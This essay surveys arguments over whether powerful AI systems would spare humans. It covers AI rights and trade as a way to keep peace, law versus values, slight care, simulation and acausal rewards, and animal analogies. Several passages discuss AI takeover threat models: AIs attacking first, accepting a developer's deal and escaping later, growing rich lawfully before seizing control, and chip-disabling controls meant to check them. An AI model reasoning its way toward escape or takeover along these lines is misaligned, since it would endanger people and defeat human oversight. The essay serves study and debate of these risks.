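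| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. So whatever humans do, the AIs do better by attacking, and the same is true of humans. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. Salib and Goldstein made the numbers up, and only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

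Threatening to punish AIs would not help, because they already expect to be deleted. Giving them a right not to be switched off might help a little. Suppose humans respect that right but still make AIs work for them, and the payoffs are 1,500 for the AIs and 3,500 for humans. The AIs would then do better to obey than to fight, which would give them a payoff of 1,000.

But that peace is fragile. If the prize for a one-sided attack were 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AIs more than 1,000 of it to make obedience worthwhile. That would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. The AIs might also doubt that humans would respect a right that required them to give up so much.

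### Many small trades

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, much as corporations can. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for an hour of computing time, and sue a buyer who didn't provide the time. Under present law, the AI's owner could confiscate whatever it earned.

A contract in which both sides promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach there might be no court left and nobody to sue. But courts can enforce small contracts. In the model, each completed trade gives both sides 3, and they can trade as often as they like. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking at the start.

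This total is a little misleading. In the model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 no matter how long it has traded, but a real AI could trade for years, keep what it had earned, and then attack. Its reason to hold back would be the trade it still expected to do, which would shrink as people became less useful.

Salib and Goldstein also leave out impatience, and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were necessary. That is true only of a very patient player. If every trade is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3 ÷ *d*. The player prefers peace only if this exceeds 5,000, which requires *d* to be less than 0.06 per cent. A player that trades once a day could therefore discount the future by almost 20 per cent a year and still prefer peace, but one that trades once a year would have to discount it by less than 0.06 per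 cent a year.

A constant risk of attack by the other side has much the same effect as impatience, because it makes future trade less certain. Even in the model, mutual attack is a stable outcome as well as peaceful trade, because each side does better to attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein hope that a change in the law would help by signalling that humans intended to trade.

They cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in one randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But these traders could not copy themselves or do without the other side's labour for ever. Trade does not guarantee peace even among people, since the European powers traded heavily with one another before going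 to war in 1914.

#### When rights would not help

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal to give AIs rights would not protect people from an AI that could destroy humanity at almost no risk and had no use for human work. In that case, they write, "We are dead either way." They think such an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful. It would need weapons that killed people quickly without damaging anything it wanted, and human labour could not save it any resource it was short of.

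A superintelligence might fit that description, either at first or later. Rights could help it do so by letting it grow rich and buy computers until it no longer needed anybody. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. They would also deny AIs a general right to privacy or to copy themselves.

People would have to enforce those rules against AIs with strong reasons to break them, so they would need to keep some power over the machines. One suggestion is a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Machines would then gain less from attacking people, while losing the chips would do people only modest harm. The system would work only until machines had chip factories that people could not reach.

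The proposal would be most useful while a free system still rented its computers and paid human technicians. At present such a system would have to hide, because anyone who discovered it could take its money. If the law let it keep honest earnings, it would have a reason to trade in the open, where people could watch it.

### Deals before an AI is free

People could also make a deal with an AI they still controlled. A developer might promise it a share of future wealth if it revealed what it really wanted and did not try to escape.

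Suppose an AI believes it has a 2 per cent chance of seizing everything, and expects deletion if it fails. If every additional resource is worth the same to it, it should accept a guaranteed 3 per cent of everything instead. If it thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the developer will keep its promise, it should demand more than 4 per cent. An AI that wanted only one laboratory would be much easier to satisfy, because it would have a 2 per cent chance of getting the laboratory by force and a 50 per cent chance by agreement, and the laboratory might be a tiny part of the developer's wealth.

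People could offer an AI much of outer space and still keep the Earth, which makes a deal easier to reach. But the two sides would find it hard to trust each other. Developers control what an AI sees, so it may be unable to tell a real offer from a test, and under present law it could not sue if they broke their word. The developers could not be sure that the AI had told them the truth. An AI that expected its chances of escape to improve might also take what they offered and escape later.

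### Law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson would rely on law rather than on people having anything to sell. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares a future with vastly more capable robots to retirement in a foreign country. A pensioner there cares more that the locals obey the law and respect her property than whether they want to hire her or what they believe about life. Hanson thinks that if robots used the same law to keep the peace with us as among themselves, people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" in a vast, rich universe.

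That income could be a very small share of the total, since keeping everyone alive in shelters would take only about two trillionths of the Sun's output. If people owned that share of a machine economy in space, and the machines respected their ownership, everyone could live without working. But many people now own almost nothing, so somebody would have to arrange for everyone to own a share.

Hanson writes in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that worrying about how far robots' values differ from ours distracts people from more useful precautions. He does not claim that robots would be harmless, and he recommends that people and robots live among each other and use the same institutions, so that many alliances include both.

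A reader of *Prefer Law to Values* objected that if developers could make robots value obedience to the law, they could give them other good values too. Hanson's argument is more interesting if the robots obey the law because breaking it would harm them, not because they value it for its own sake.

### Would machines get rich without violence?

One reason machines might obey the law is that they could become rich without breaking it. A machine that is better than people at everything can sell its work, invest the earnings and soon own nearly everything without fighting anybody. It would then have little to gain by robbing people. Suppose machines already own 99 per cent of the world's wealth, and their wealth doubles every year. Stealing the last 1 per cent would gain them only about as much as they earn in five days. If a war might delay their growth by a week, they would do better to leave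 people their property.

Competition could slow this route, because developers could train rival AIs that worked without pay. The law would also have to change before an AI could own what it earned. The calculation assumes that the last 1 per cent is ordinary property. If that 1 per cent included the right to stop machines from building on farmland or heating the atmosphere, taking it might speed up their growth by much more than five days.

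A machine might also obey the law only until it no longer had to. Getting rich lawfully would then be a stage in a takeover, with unusually little risk to the machine. Defenders of lawful enrichment reply that by then people would pose no threat and own little worth stealing. That removes two motives for killing them, but the first factories would still need land and cooling, and a machine able to ignore the law might build them even if doing so killed people.

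### Why keep a law that protects the powerless?

Young people are mostly stronger than old people, yet they don't band together to take old people's houses. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* looks for reasons for such restraint that don't depend on human sympathy. It describes law as an agreement among a very large group to side with the victim whenever some members try to dominate others. This can protect people who have no power of their own, provided enough powerful members keep to the agreement.

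The essay gives two reasons why selfish machines might not rob people. A machine would first have to recruit a majority to do it safely, and any machine it approached could report the plot. A successful robbery would also set a precedent, and the machines that had joined in might be robbed next.

Suppose 100 equally powerful machines own 99 per cent of everything between them, and people own the other 1 per cent. If 60 of the machines take everything people own and split it equally, each becomes about 1.7 per cent richer. A machine that thought the robbery would raise its chance of losing everything by 2 percentage points should refuse to join.

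The danger is that machines might see people as a special case. The essay warns that an obvious line between people and machines would make it easier for machines to organise a robbery of people, because each machine could expect the others to take the same side. It would also make the robbery less likely to lead to others. "Take everything from humans, and nothing from machines" is a very clear line. People already take land from wild animals without making their own houses less secure. The essay therefore recommends avoiding separate laws for people and machines, and welcomes a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures that would blur the line.

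Machines might have a selfish reason to protect the weak if they expected to become weak themselves. A model that newer ones will soon surpass is somewhat like a worker approaching retirement, and might want a law that protects the property of the obsolete. But unlike an old person, it might be able to upgrade itself, and the machines could write a law that protected outdated machines but not people.

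Human history supports both sides. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the property of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese trader, because they could not recover their loans if the Inquisition imprisoned the borrower. The attack on one group's property made other traders' business less secure, as the argument from precedent predicts, but the Inquisition carried on anyway.

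None of this would restrain a machine stronger than all the others combined, since nobody could punish it. Law is more promising if many machines have similar power, cannot easily conspire, and already depend on the same courts and property records as people.

### What the law would have to cover

Even machines that never stole anything could make the Earth uninhabitable. They could buy farmland at the market price until food was too expensive for anyone who had not sold them land. Each of their factories could lawfully add a little heat to the air. To prevent this, the law would have to limit what machines did with their own property. The machines would have much less reason to keep such limits than to keep the rules that protected them from one another.

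Other species would be in a worse position than people. Whales and forests cannot sue and own no property that a machine would have to respect, so the law could protect them only if people or machines wanted it to.

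## Would machines value living things?

A machine that wanted living things to continue would spare them even if no contract or court required it to. It might want this because life was useful to it, because it had concluded that killing was wrong, or because its training had left it with some liking for people. It might also spare living things to please somebody more powerful. Keeping the Earth habitable would probably take less than a billionth of the resources machines could eventually use, so even a weak reason might be enough.

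### Curiosity

Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) describes a later version of the curiosity he expects free machines to have. A machine records what it observes and tries to store the record in as little space as possible. Whenever it discovers a pattern, it can shorten the record, and it receives a reward for the space it saves. It therefore looks for things it can't yet compress but expects to compress after learning more.

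Suppose the machine films a pond in a million bits. It learns that frogs call at dusk, which lets it store the film in 700,000 bits and earns it 300,000 points. A subtler pattern cuts the film to 690,000 bits and earns another 10,000. When the machine expects no further saving, it stops studying the pond, although the frogs are as complicated as ever. Static on a television screen holds no reward either, because there is no pattern to find. The machine will also drop a subject if it can make the same progress elsewhere with less effort.

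The machine values learning about frogs more than the frogs themselves, and Schmidhuber accepts in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber* that its fascination with life would fade. But that interest might only have to last until most of the machines' industry had moved into space. Some research on living things is slow however fast the researcher thinks, because an oak takes decades to grow, and life keeps producing new things to study.

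A more serious problem is that a machine could be curious about living things without wanting them to do well. Schmidhuber's design rewards whichever experiments teach the machine most, and poisoning a lake may teach it more than watching one. The machine could also satisfy its curiosity with a few specimens while its factories ruined the rest of the planet.

In an open letter asking future AIs to spare life on Earth, Chakrabarti (2025) gives a reason that might last longer. A machine that expects to know much more later should hesitate to destroy something it may then find a use for. For example, if it ever met other evolved beings in space, humans would be a useful guide to how such beings behave. If the machine sees a one-in-a-million chance that life will turn out to be worth a thousandth of all its resources, then keeping life is worth a billionth of its resources on average, about as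 much as it would have to give up.

But a machine could keep most of that option by storing DNA, brain scans and recordings. Chakrabarti partly concedes this by asking any AI determined to destroy the biosphere to first make sure that it can restore it.

### A planet that needs cooling

James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed that living things help to keep the Earth fit for life, thought machines would need the biosphere to keep the planet cool. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted electronic beings that would think about 10,000 times faster than people and see us much as we see plants, but he did not expect them to exterminate us. The Sun is slowly getting hotter, and the Earth stays cool partly because plants and plankton remove carbon dioxide from the air. Lovelock thought that above about 50 °C an ocean-covered planet would become too hostile even for electronic life.

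However, the Sun brightens by only about 1 per cent every 100 million years, so machines would have plenty of time to find other ways to keep the Earth cool. A sunshade in space that blocked 1 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth would need a few million square kilometres of thin film. That would be a modest project for an industry that could cover an area the size of Africa with solar panels. If machines preferred to use organisms, algae and microbes could do much of the work without people or whales.

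Machines would also have to deal with a more urgent source of heat, their own factories. Plants could offset only a small part of that heat by removing carbon dioxide. Lovelock's argument also depends on machines staying on Earth. If they left, as Schmidhuber expects, they would not need to keep the planet cool.

### Does intelligence bring moral insight?

If the orthogonality thesis is right, almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. A mind much wiser than ours therefore need not be kinder, though many people expect it to be. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a machine can use that skill to pursue any goal.

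The thesis fits the philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anybody to act. Believing that the house is on fire makes you run only if you want to live. But Bostrom does not rely on Hume. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate people by themselves, a machine might have stronger desires, might never acquire those beliefs, or might have nothing that resembles human beliefs and desires.

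Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he never minds what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain next Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at planning, and that a machine with equally strange priorities could be very powerful.

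The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. Bostrom separately claimed in 2012 that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. He made that claim before developers began to train their most capable systems on vast amounts of human writing.

#### Would a superintelligence reconsider its goals?

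Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology, object to how others use the orthogonality thesis, not to the thesis itself. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they reconstruct the usual argument for danger from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

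To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, which covers everything people can do, including thinking about whether their goals are good. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. An argument that relies on both claims is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two different senses.

Müller and Cannon then try giving "intelligence" one meaning throughout the argument. If it means general intelligence, they doubt the orthogonality thesis. People who had grown up wanting only to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and change it, and they see no reason why a far more intelligent machine couldn't do the same. If it means instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the machine would get out of control. The program AlphaZero plays chess and Go better than any human, but it has no information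 about the world beyond the board. They accept that such an AI could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that a superintelligence could certainly think about ethics but would probably not change its goal as a result. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips each would lead to. Switching would usually lead to fewer, so it keeps its goal.

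Häggström allows for exceptions in which a machine would change its own goal. A stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless a paperclip-maximizing machine adopted conservation as its goal, and offer it a permanent heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agreed. The machine would then rewrite its goal because doing so would leave more paperclips in existence.

Müller and Cannon are right that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its goals. But their argument also requires it to care about what it concludes, and it could understand ethics without caring, just as a burglar may know that stealing is wrong and steal anyway.

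#### What the moral realist needs

Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable goal of making paperclips, which a moral realist may deny. Moral realism is the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anybody thinks or wants. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes the hopeful argument that if moral realism is true and an AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective values regardless of what its designers want.

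Häggström points out that realism alone would not be enough. Three things would have to be true:

- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent being can find out what they are.
- Any sufficiently intelligent being that knows them will act on them.

Philosophers dispute all three conditions. In a survey of philosophers that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014, 56 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Only 35 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that moral judgements are inherently motivating. That view is weaker than the last condition, because a person can feel some motivation to do the right thing and still not do it.

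Objective morality might not favour people either. Bostrom considers the possibility that the right thing to do is to create as much pleasure as possible. A machine that acted on this would turn all the matter it could reach, including human bodies, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. In *Superintelligence* he suggested a compromise in which people kept the Milky Way and the machines used the other hundred billion galaxies to create pleasure. But a machine that was sure only pleasure mattered would have no moral reason to leave us the Milky Way.

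Häggström credits the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong with a middle position. If a machine can revise its goals, they might drift towards one of several stable end points. There would be very many end points under the orthogonality thesis, and only one under the strongest form of moral realism. If there were a few, and some included valuing living things, whether a machine came to value them would depend on the goals its training first gave it.

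#### Values learned from human writing

Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, thinks present AI systems already have a good starting point. He argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models learn human values together with human knowledge, because the writing they learn from is full of both. He also thinks they need those values to be intelligent at all, because any real situation offers far more possible actions and consequences than a computer could examine. Values help decide which ones deserve attention, and he thinks an AI that separated intelligence from values would be overwhelmed by irrelevant possibilities.

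This is a good reason to expect a language model to know what people care about, but a weaker reason to expect it to care about the same things, since a sense of what is relevant to people can also help a machine deceive them. Heylighen's reassurance also depends on his claim that language models have no goals of their own and act on what users ask for, whereas a free system would no longer be taking requests.

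### A very small preference

A machine might spare humans even if it shared few of their values. *Slight care* is a preference for human survival just strong enough that an AI would devote about a billionth of its resources to it. Christiano argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the dispute depends on whether machines would have even this slight preference, because it would outweigh anything they could gain from using up the Earth.

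Christiano points out that a trillionth of everything the world produces is about $100 a year, and a billionth is about $100,000. Humanity would willingly spend much more than $100 a year on aims such as preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that hardly anybody believes in. He expects AIs to form their preferences in a similarly messy way. There are many ways an AI might come to care a little about the civilisation that created it, and he knows of no convincing account of AI psychology that would rule out all of them. But the same reasoning applies to dislike, because a tiny wish for people to be gone would also outweigh any effect on resources.

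In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that there is perhaps an 85 per cent chance that AIs that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because somebody else would reward them. He gives about a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough to protect people from the industrial expansion. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.80, or roughly 70 per cent. He also gives about a 30 per cent chance of a strong motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. Including this possibility lowers the chance that the motive is not enough from 20 to about 15 per cent, and raises the overall estimate slightly, to 72 per cent.

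Slight care might fail because of impatience or competition, and Greenblatt adds that the AIs might never get round to acting on it. People and organisations are bad at pursuing aims that matter very little to them, even when it would be easy, though he thinks AIs running a huge industrial project might do better. Slight care would also do little to stop machines from killing people to win power, because they would then have far more at stake than a billionth of their resources.

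These are one researcher's guesses, and the result depends mostly on the first, the 85 per cent chance of at least a little care. A reader who commented on the notes put that chance at 10 to 15 per cent at most, which would lower the result from 72 per cent to between 9 and 13 per cent.

An AI's preference for sparing people can easily be too weak to protect them. In the reader's example, an AI loses 1 point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses. It would lose as many points by killing eight billion people as by giving up eight million stars. The reader thinks this is reason enough for the AI to slow its expansion and spare them, but thousands of stars move out of reach every second, so eight million are gone within about an hour. If 10²¹ stars are in reach, a month's delay loses about 17 billion of them. To accept that delay, the AI would have to value each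 person at roughly two stars, or 2,000 points instead of 1.

#### Would a little care be easier to instil?

Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit about humans is almost as hard as aligning it completely, because the care would have to last after the AI had become vastly more capable and had thought through what it wanted. He and Yudkowsky argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, that partial success at alignment could mean an AI that cares about something that merely resembles human welfare. They are responding to the common picture of alignment as a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, on which an AI that behaves well 95 per cent of the time is 95 per cent good.

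Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with millions of preferences, one of which is for "free people getting what they want". They list several ways the AI might interpret this. It could grant every wish, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity. It could hold people to the moral views of the 2020s forever. It could count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict any of these outcomes. They doubt that an AI would pick up such a stray preference, or that the preference would survive once the AI began to redesign itself.

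They also expect preferences to interfere with one another. Some people who love nature would still remove mosquitoes that kill children, or parasites that eat their hosts alive. Similarly, a machine that was fond of people might change whatever it disliked about them. Soares calls the result a facsimile of humanity and does not count it as survival.

The examples are better evidence against a good future than against survival, because people are still alive in most of them. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans. Part of his disagreement with Christiano is therefore about whether altered people would count as survivors. Greenblatt would also count it as death if the machine changed people drastically without their informed consent.

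Machines could also leave people alone without understanding what makes them flourish. A reader of Soares's essay suggests that AIs trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. This would give them a reason not to harm people who already existed, and perhaps animals too, though it would not make them want to create people if there were none.

Learning to leave the Earth alone seems easier than learning everything that matters to human welfare. But machines that surrounded the Sun with mirrors could darken or heat the Earth, so they would have to count both as interference and make some effort to avoid them.

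It is uncertain whether a slight preference for sparing people would last. The usual reason for an agent to protect its final goals, as Bostrom describes it, would apply to minor goals as well as major ones. But he also notes that an agent may delete part of a goal if the chance of it ever mattering is too small to justify the resources needed to store it. A wish to spare people would take little storage and would matter from the start, so it should be fairly likely to last unless some other goal distorted it.

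### Rewards from elsewhere

A machine that did not care about people might still spare them if someone else would reward it for doing so. In the simplest case, it meets aliens who care what happened to humanity. Soares thinks it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. Chakrabarti adds that aliens might already know about us from the radio signals humans have sent out for decades, and might not trust a machine that had destroyed its makers.

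The reward could also come from people running a simulation. Christiano suggests that humans who had kept control of their AIs might create simulated worlds in which an AI wrongly believes it has defeated humanity, and then reward it if it behaves kindly. An AI that had really won could not rule out being in one of these worlds. Suppose it puts the chance at one in a million, and expects the reward for mercy to be 1 per cent of a real universe. Mercy would then gain it one part in 100 million on average, ten times the billionth it would give up by sparing the Earth.

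The strangest proposal is *acausal trade*, a bargain between parties who can never affect each other. If you play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself, the copy will make the same choice as you, although you have no influence over it. Some philosophers conclude that you should cooperate. A large enough universe might contain many distant civilisations that reason like the AI. By being kind to the beings in its power, the AI would gain evidence that similar minds elsewhere were being kind to beings it cared about. Researchers call this *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. In other versions, humans in parallel branches of reality, if such branches exist, would look after an AI's interests on condition that it spared us.

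Many people distrust these arguments, which might support almost any behaviour. One unseen civilisation could reward machines for mercy and another for expanding as fast as possible, and an AI has little evidence about which kind is more common. Greenblatt, who takes outside rewards seriously, admits that distant parties might have better uses for their resources and that an AI might not care about such bargains. Soares says evidential cooperation has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked closely at it.

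Even kind aliens might not help. The reader who doubted Greenblatt's 85 per cent pointed out that the aliens would have to regret the loss of humans in particular, and not accept a trillion other happy beings instead. They might also be content with stored copies of humans.

Another participant in the discussion of Soares's essay took trades of this kind seriously but still thought it "totally insane" to depend on them. Policy probably shouldn't depend on them, but such a trade could still work, because an AI might spare people for even a small chance of a large reward.

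One of Chakrabarti's arguments doesn't depend on aliens or simulators. A machine that spread through the galaxy would have to rely on copies and successors too far away to supervise, and some might develop goals of their own. By sparing its makers, the machine would help establish a norm that might later protect it. But a successor strong enough to attack it would have to choose to follow that norm. It might also conclude that the norm applied only to machines.

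### Making machines care on purpose

Geoffrey Hinton wants developers to give AIs something like maternal instincts rather than leave to chance whether they value living things. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he said, as quoted in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *They're going to be much smarter than us*. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he predicted that any smart AI would soon adopt the goals of staying alive and gaining more control, according to Fortune (2025). He thinks trying to dominate such a machine is a mistake. He proposes maternal instincts because the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

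He also answered the worry that a superintelligence would remove the instinct. In a speech that Palmer reported, he said that most AI mothers would not want to get rid of it because they would not want humans to die. Bostrom's point that agents protect their goals would then work in people's favour, because if developers could make an AI care about people, its intelligence would help to preserve that care.

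Hinton later repeated the proposal at the Enercare Centre, where he argued that more powerful AI was inevitable because AI had already proved so useful, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*. He was still promoting the proposal in a radio interview in February 2026.

The proposal describes a goal but not a way to reach it. Human mothers care for their babies because of hormones, nerves and social pressures that evolution took millions of years to shape. AIs have none of these, so developers would have to train them to care. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, this training might instead produce a machine devoted to something slightly different from a living, growing person. They think people could one day build an AI that reliably does what we mean, without having to list every human value, but they do not think present training methods can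 do it.

Success would also mean giving up control, even though people would be safe and well looked after. "You can't fire your mother," Hinton says (quoted in TechCentral.ie, 2026). A baby controls its mother only in the sense that she responds to its cries. She decides where it lives, what it eats and when it sleeps. People might also depend on their machines for ever, whereas a child eventually grows up.

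Hinton's model is also a bond between a parent and a child of the same species. A free superintelligence would be a different kind of being from us, so how people treat other animals may be a closer comparison.

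## What does the human treatment of other species suggest?

Humans are the only species known to have become far more capable than all the others, so both sides use them as evidence. Schmidhuber points to frogs, which people mostly leave alone. Soares points to horses, whose numbers collapsed once people had cars. The wider record supports both views, because an animal's fate has depended on whether people ignored it, used it, liked it or wanted its habitat.

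### The record so far

By weight, humans make up 36 per cent of the world's mammals, while livestock and pets make up 59 per cent and wild mammals only 5 per cent, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) reported similar shares. Cattle alone outweigh people, and the world's dogs weigh about as much as all its wild land mammals. The wild share is the least certain, because researchers have population counts for only about 6 per cent of wild land mammal species and model the rest, but it is well below 10 per cent.

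The table shows how the weight of land mammals has changed, in millions of tonnes.

| | Wild | Humans and domesticated animals |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years ago | 120 | Almost none |
| 10,000 years ago | 90 | Almost none |
| 1850 | 50 | 200 |
| Today | About 20 | About 1,100 |

The oldest figures are rough, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that people who quote them ignore the uncertainty.

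People did a lot of damage to other species long before they had industry. More than 178 species of large mammal died out around the end of the last ice age (Ritchie, 2021). *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* estimates the past populations of 139 surviving large species from their DNA. It finds that 91 per cent of them declined, the largest most of all, and that the spread of humans explains the timing better than climate change does. The total weight of large wild animals fell by 92 to 95 per cent over 50,000 years.

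Most species have still survived, as Schmidhuber would expect. *Circling the drain* counts just under 700 vertebrate species recorded as extinct, or extinct in the wild, over the last 520 years, about 1 per cent of those known. But a species can survive while most of its members disappear. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the total weight of wild marine mammals has fallen by about 70 per cent since the 1850s, although only about 2 per cent of their species have died out. Humanity would still count as a surviving species if its population fell by the same proportion, a loss of more than five billion people.

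Many more species are in danger. By December 2026, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species, had assessed more than 180,000 species and considered 50,633 of them (28 per cent) threatened, according to Infobae's *Los moluscos de agua dulce en peligro* (2026). The World Economic Forum's *Over a quarter of species measured are at risk of extinction* (2019) gave the share as 27 per cent in 2019, when the list covered about 106,000 species, so the number of threatened species has grown mainly because the IUCN has assessed more species. IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews biodiversity research, gave a much higher figure of about a million threatened species in 2019. It applied the share of threatened species in well-studied groups to the roughly eight million species thought to exist, with a lower share for insects.

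### Ignored until they are in the way

There are still lots of frogs, as Schmidhuber says, but amphibians are doing worse than most animals. The IUCN considers 41 per cent of amphibian species threatened, compared with 26 per cent of mammals and 11 per cent of birds, according to TSN's *Земля наближається до масового вимирання*, a Ukrainian news report. Hardly anybody dislikes frogs or competes with them. People drain frogs' ponds and clear their forests for other reasons, and have spread a deadly skin fungus by trading live amphibians.

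In July 2026, for example, the IUCN moved the desert rain frog of Namibia and South Africa from "near threatened" to "vulnerable" because of diamond mining and new energy infrastructure, according to ABC Color's *La actualización de la Lista Roja eleva a más de 49.500* (2026). A new industry run by machines would also start by building mines and power plants.

Remoteness has not protected animals either. Of 201 mollusc species that live only around hot springs on the ocean floor, at depths of up to 5,000 metres, 125 are threatened because companies want to mine there. Many of these species were unknown until about a decade ago. Emperor penguins also live far from people, but greenhouse gases from other continents are melting their ice, even though nobody wants it. The penguin population could halve by the 2080s, according to IUCN's *Emperor penguin and Antarctic fur seal now Endangered due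 to climate change* (2026). Waste heat from machines would reach people in the same indirect way.

The frog comparison applies only to frogs that live on land people have no plans to use, but people would be living next to the machines' first factories.

The pattern of land protection gives Schmidhuber some support for the time after the machines' industry has moved into space. Anthropocene Magazine's *We're way closer to protecting 30% of the planet than we knew* (2026) explains that people have been most willing to protect ice and bare rock, partly because few of them want to farm or live there. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (2026), the biophysicist Gregory Stock argues that machines would find the whole Earth unattractive, because AI does best in a cold vacuum and has no reason to compete with us for a warm, wet planet. If he is right, the Earth might be to machines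 what Antarctica is to people, though people can harm animals there, such as the emperor penguin, without wanting the land.

### Useful animals

Cattle make up 38 per cent of the weight of all mammals because people eat them and drink their milk. By that measure they are the most successful mammals on Earth, but their owners decide where they live, whether they breed and when they die. Most beef cattle die by the age of two or three, although a cow can live for about twenty years.

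In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people keep cows largely because they don't yet know how to turn the same materials into something more useful. Companies are trying to grow meat without animals, and he thinks the number of cows might collapse if they succeed. *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships* reports that livestock production occupies 26 per cent of the world's land, and gives one estimate that cultured meat could free up to 99 per cent of the land that meat production uses. Some of that land might go back to wildlife, so a change that is bad for cows could be good for wild animals. Similarly, machines that no longer needed human workers might leave other species more room, or they might build on the land themselves.

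Stock hopes that people would be useful to a superintelligence as cattle are to us. People already build data centres, power plants and chip factories for AI, so he sees no reason for a superintelligence to get rid of them. He also describes how it could do so. It would wait a hundred years while people built robots that could do all human work and came to depend on AI for everything, and then it would switch itself off and leave them helpless. Stock doesn't expect this to happen, but in his scenario people are useful only until the robots can do their work.

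Being useful to humans is worse for animals that nobody owns or breeds. *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* reports that people in the region ate about 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022, and predicts that wildlife near villages will become scarcer unless somebody manages the hunting. Hunters have a reason to kill an animal now, because someone else may kill it if they wait.

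### Horses after the motor car

The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by nearly 90 per cent, from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, as cars, lorries and tractors replaced them. Owners sent many to slaughter and stopped breeding replacements, which required no hostility towards the animals.

For a long time, new machines made horses more useful. Railways needed horses to carry goods to and from stations, and the economic historian Gregory Clark notes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that the number of working horses in England did not peak until 1901, at 3.25 million. By 1924 there were fewer than two million. Anyone who judged horses' prospects by their first seventy years alongside steam locomotives would have been too optimistic, and people whose work AI makes more valuable at first could make the same mistake.

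Horses declined because people controlled their breeding, but people decide for themselves whether to have children. Machines that no longer needed human workers would therefore reduce the human population only if they also took the land, food or energy that people live on, or made these too expensive.

The United States still has more than six million horses, although modern surveys are not directly comparable with the old farm counts. People keep most of them for riding, racing and company. Soares accepts that the remaining horses survive because some people like them. He says an AI that cared about people in the same way would not kill people, but he doesn't think anybody knows how to build one.

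### Animals that people like

Hunting had wiped out the Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, in the wild by the 1970s. Zoos and breeding programmes had kept some alive, and more than 1,200 adults now live free in Saudi Arabia, Oman, the United Arab Emirates and Israel, according to Infobae. Countries banned sei whale hunting in the late 1970s, and the number of adults has since risen from about 15,000 to 45,000. That is still 50 to 70 per cent below the 1956 population.

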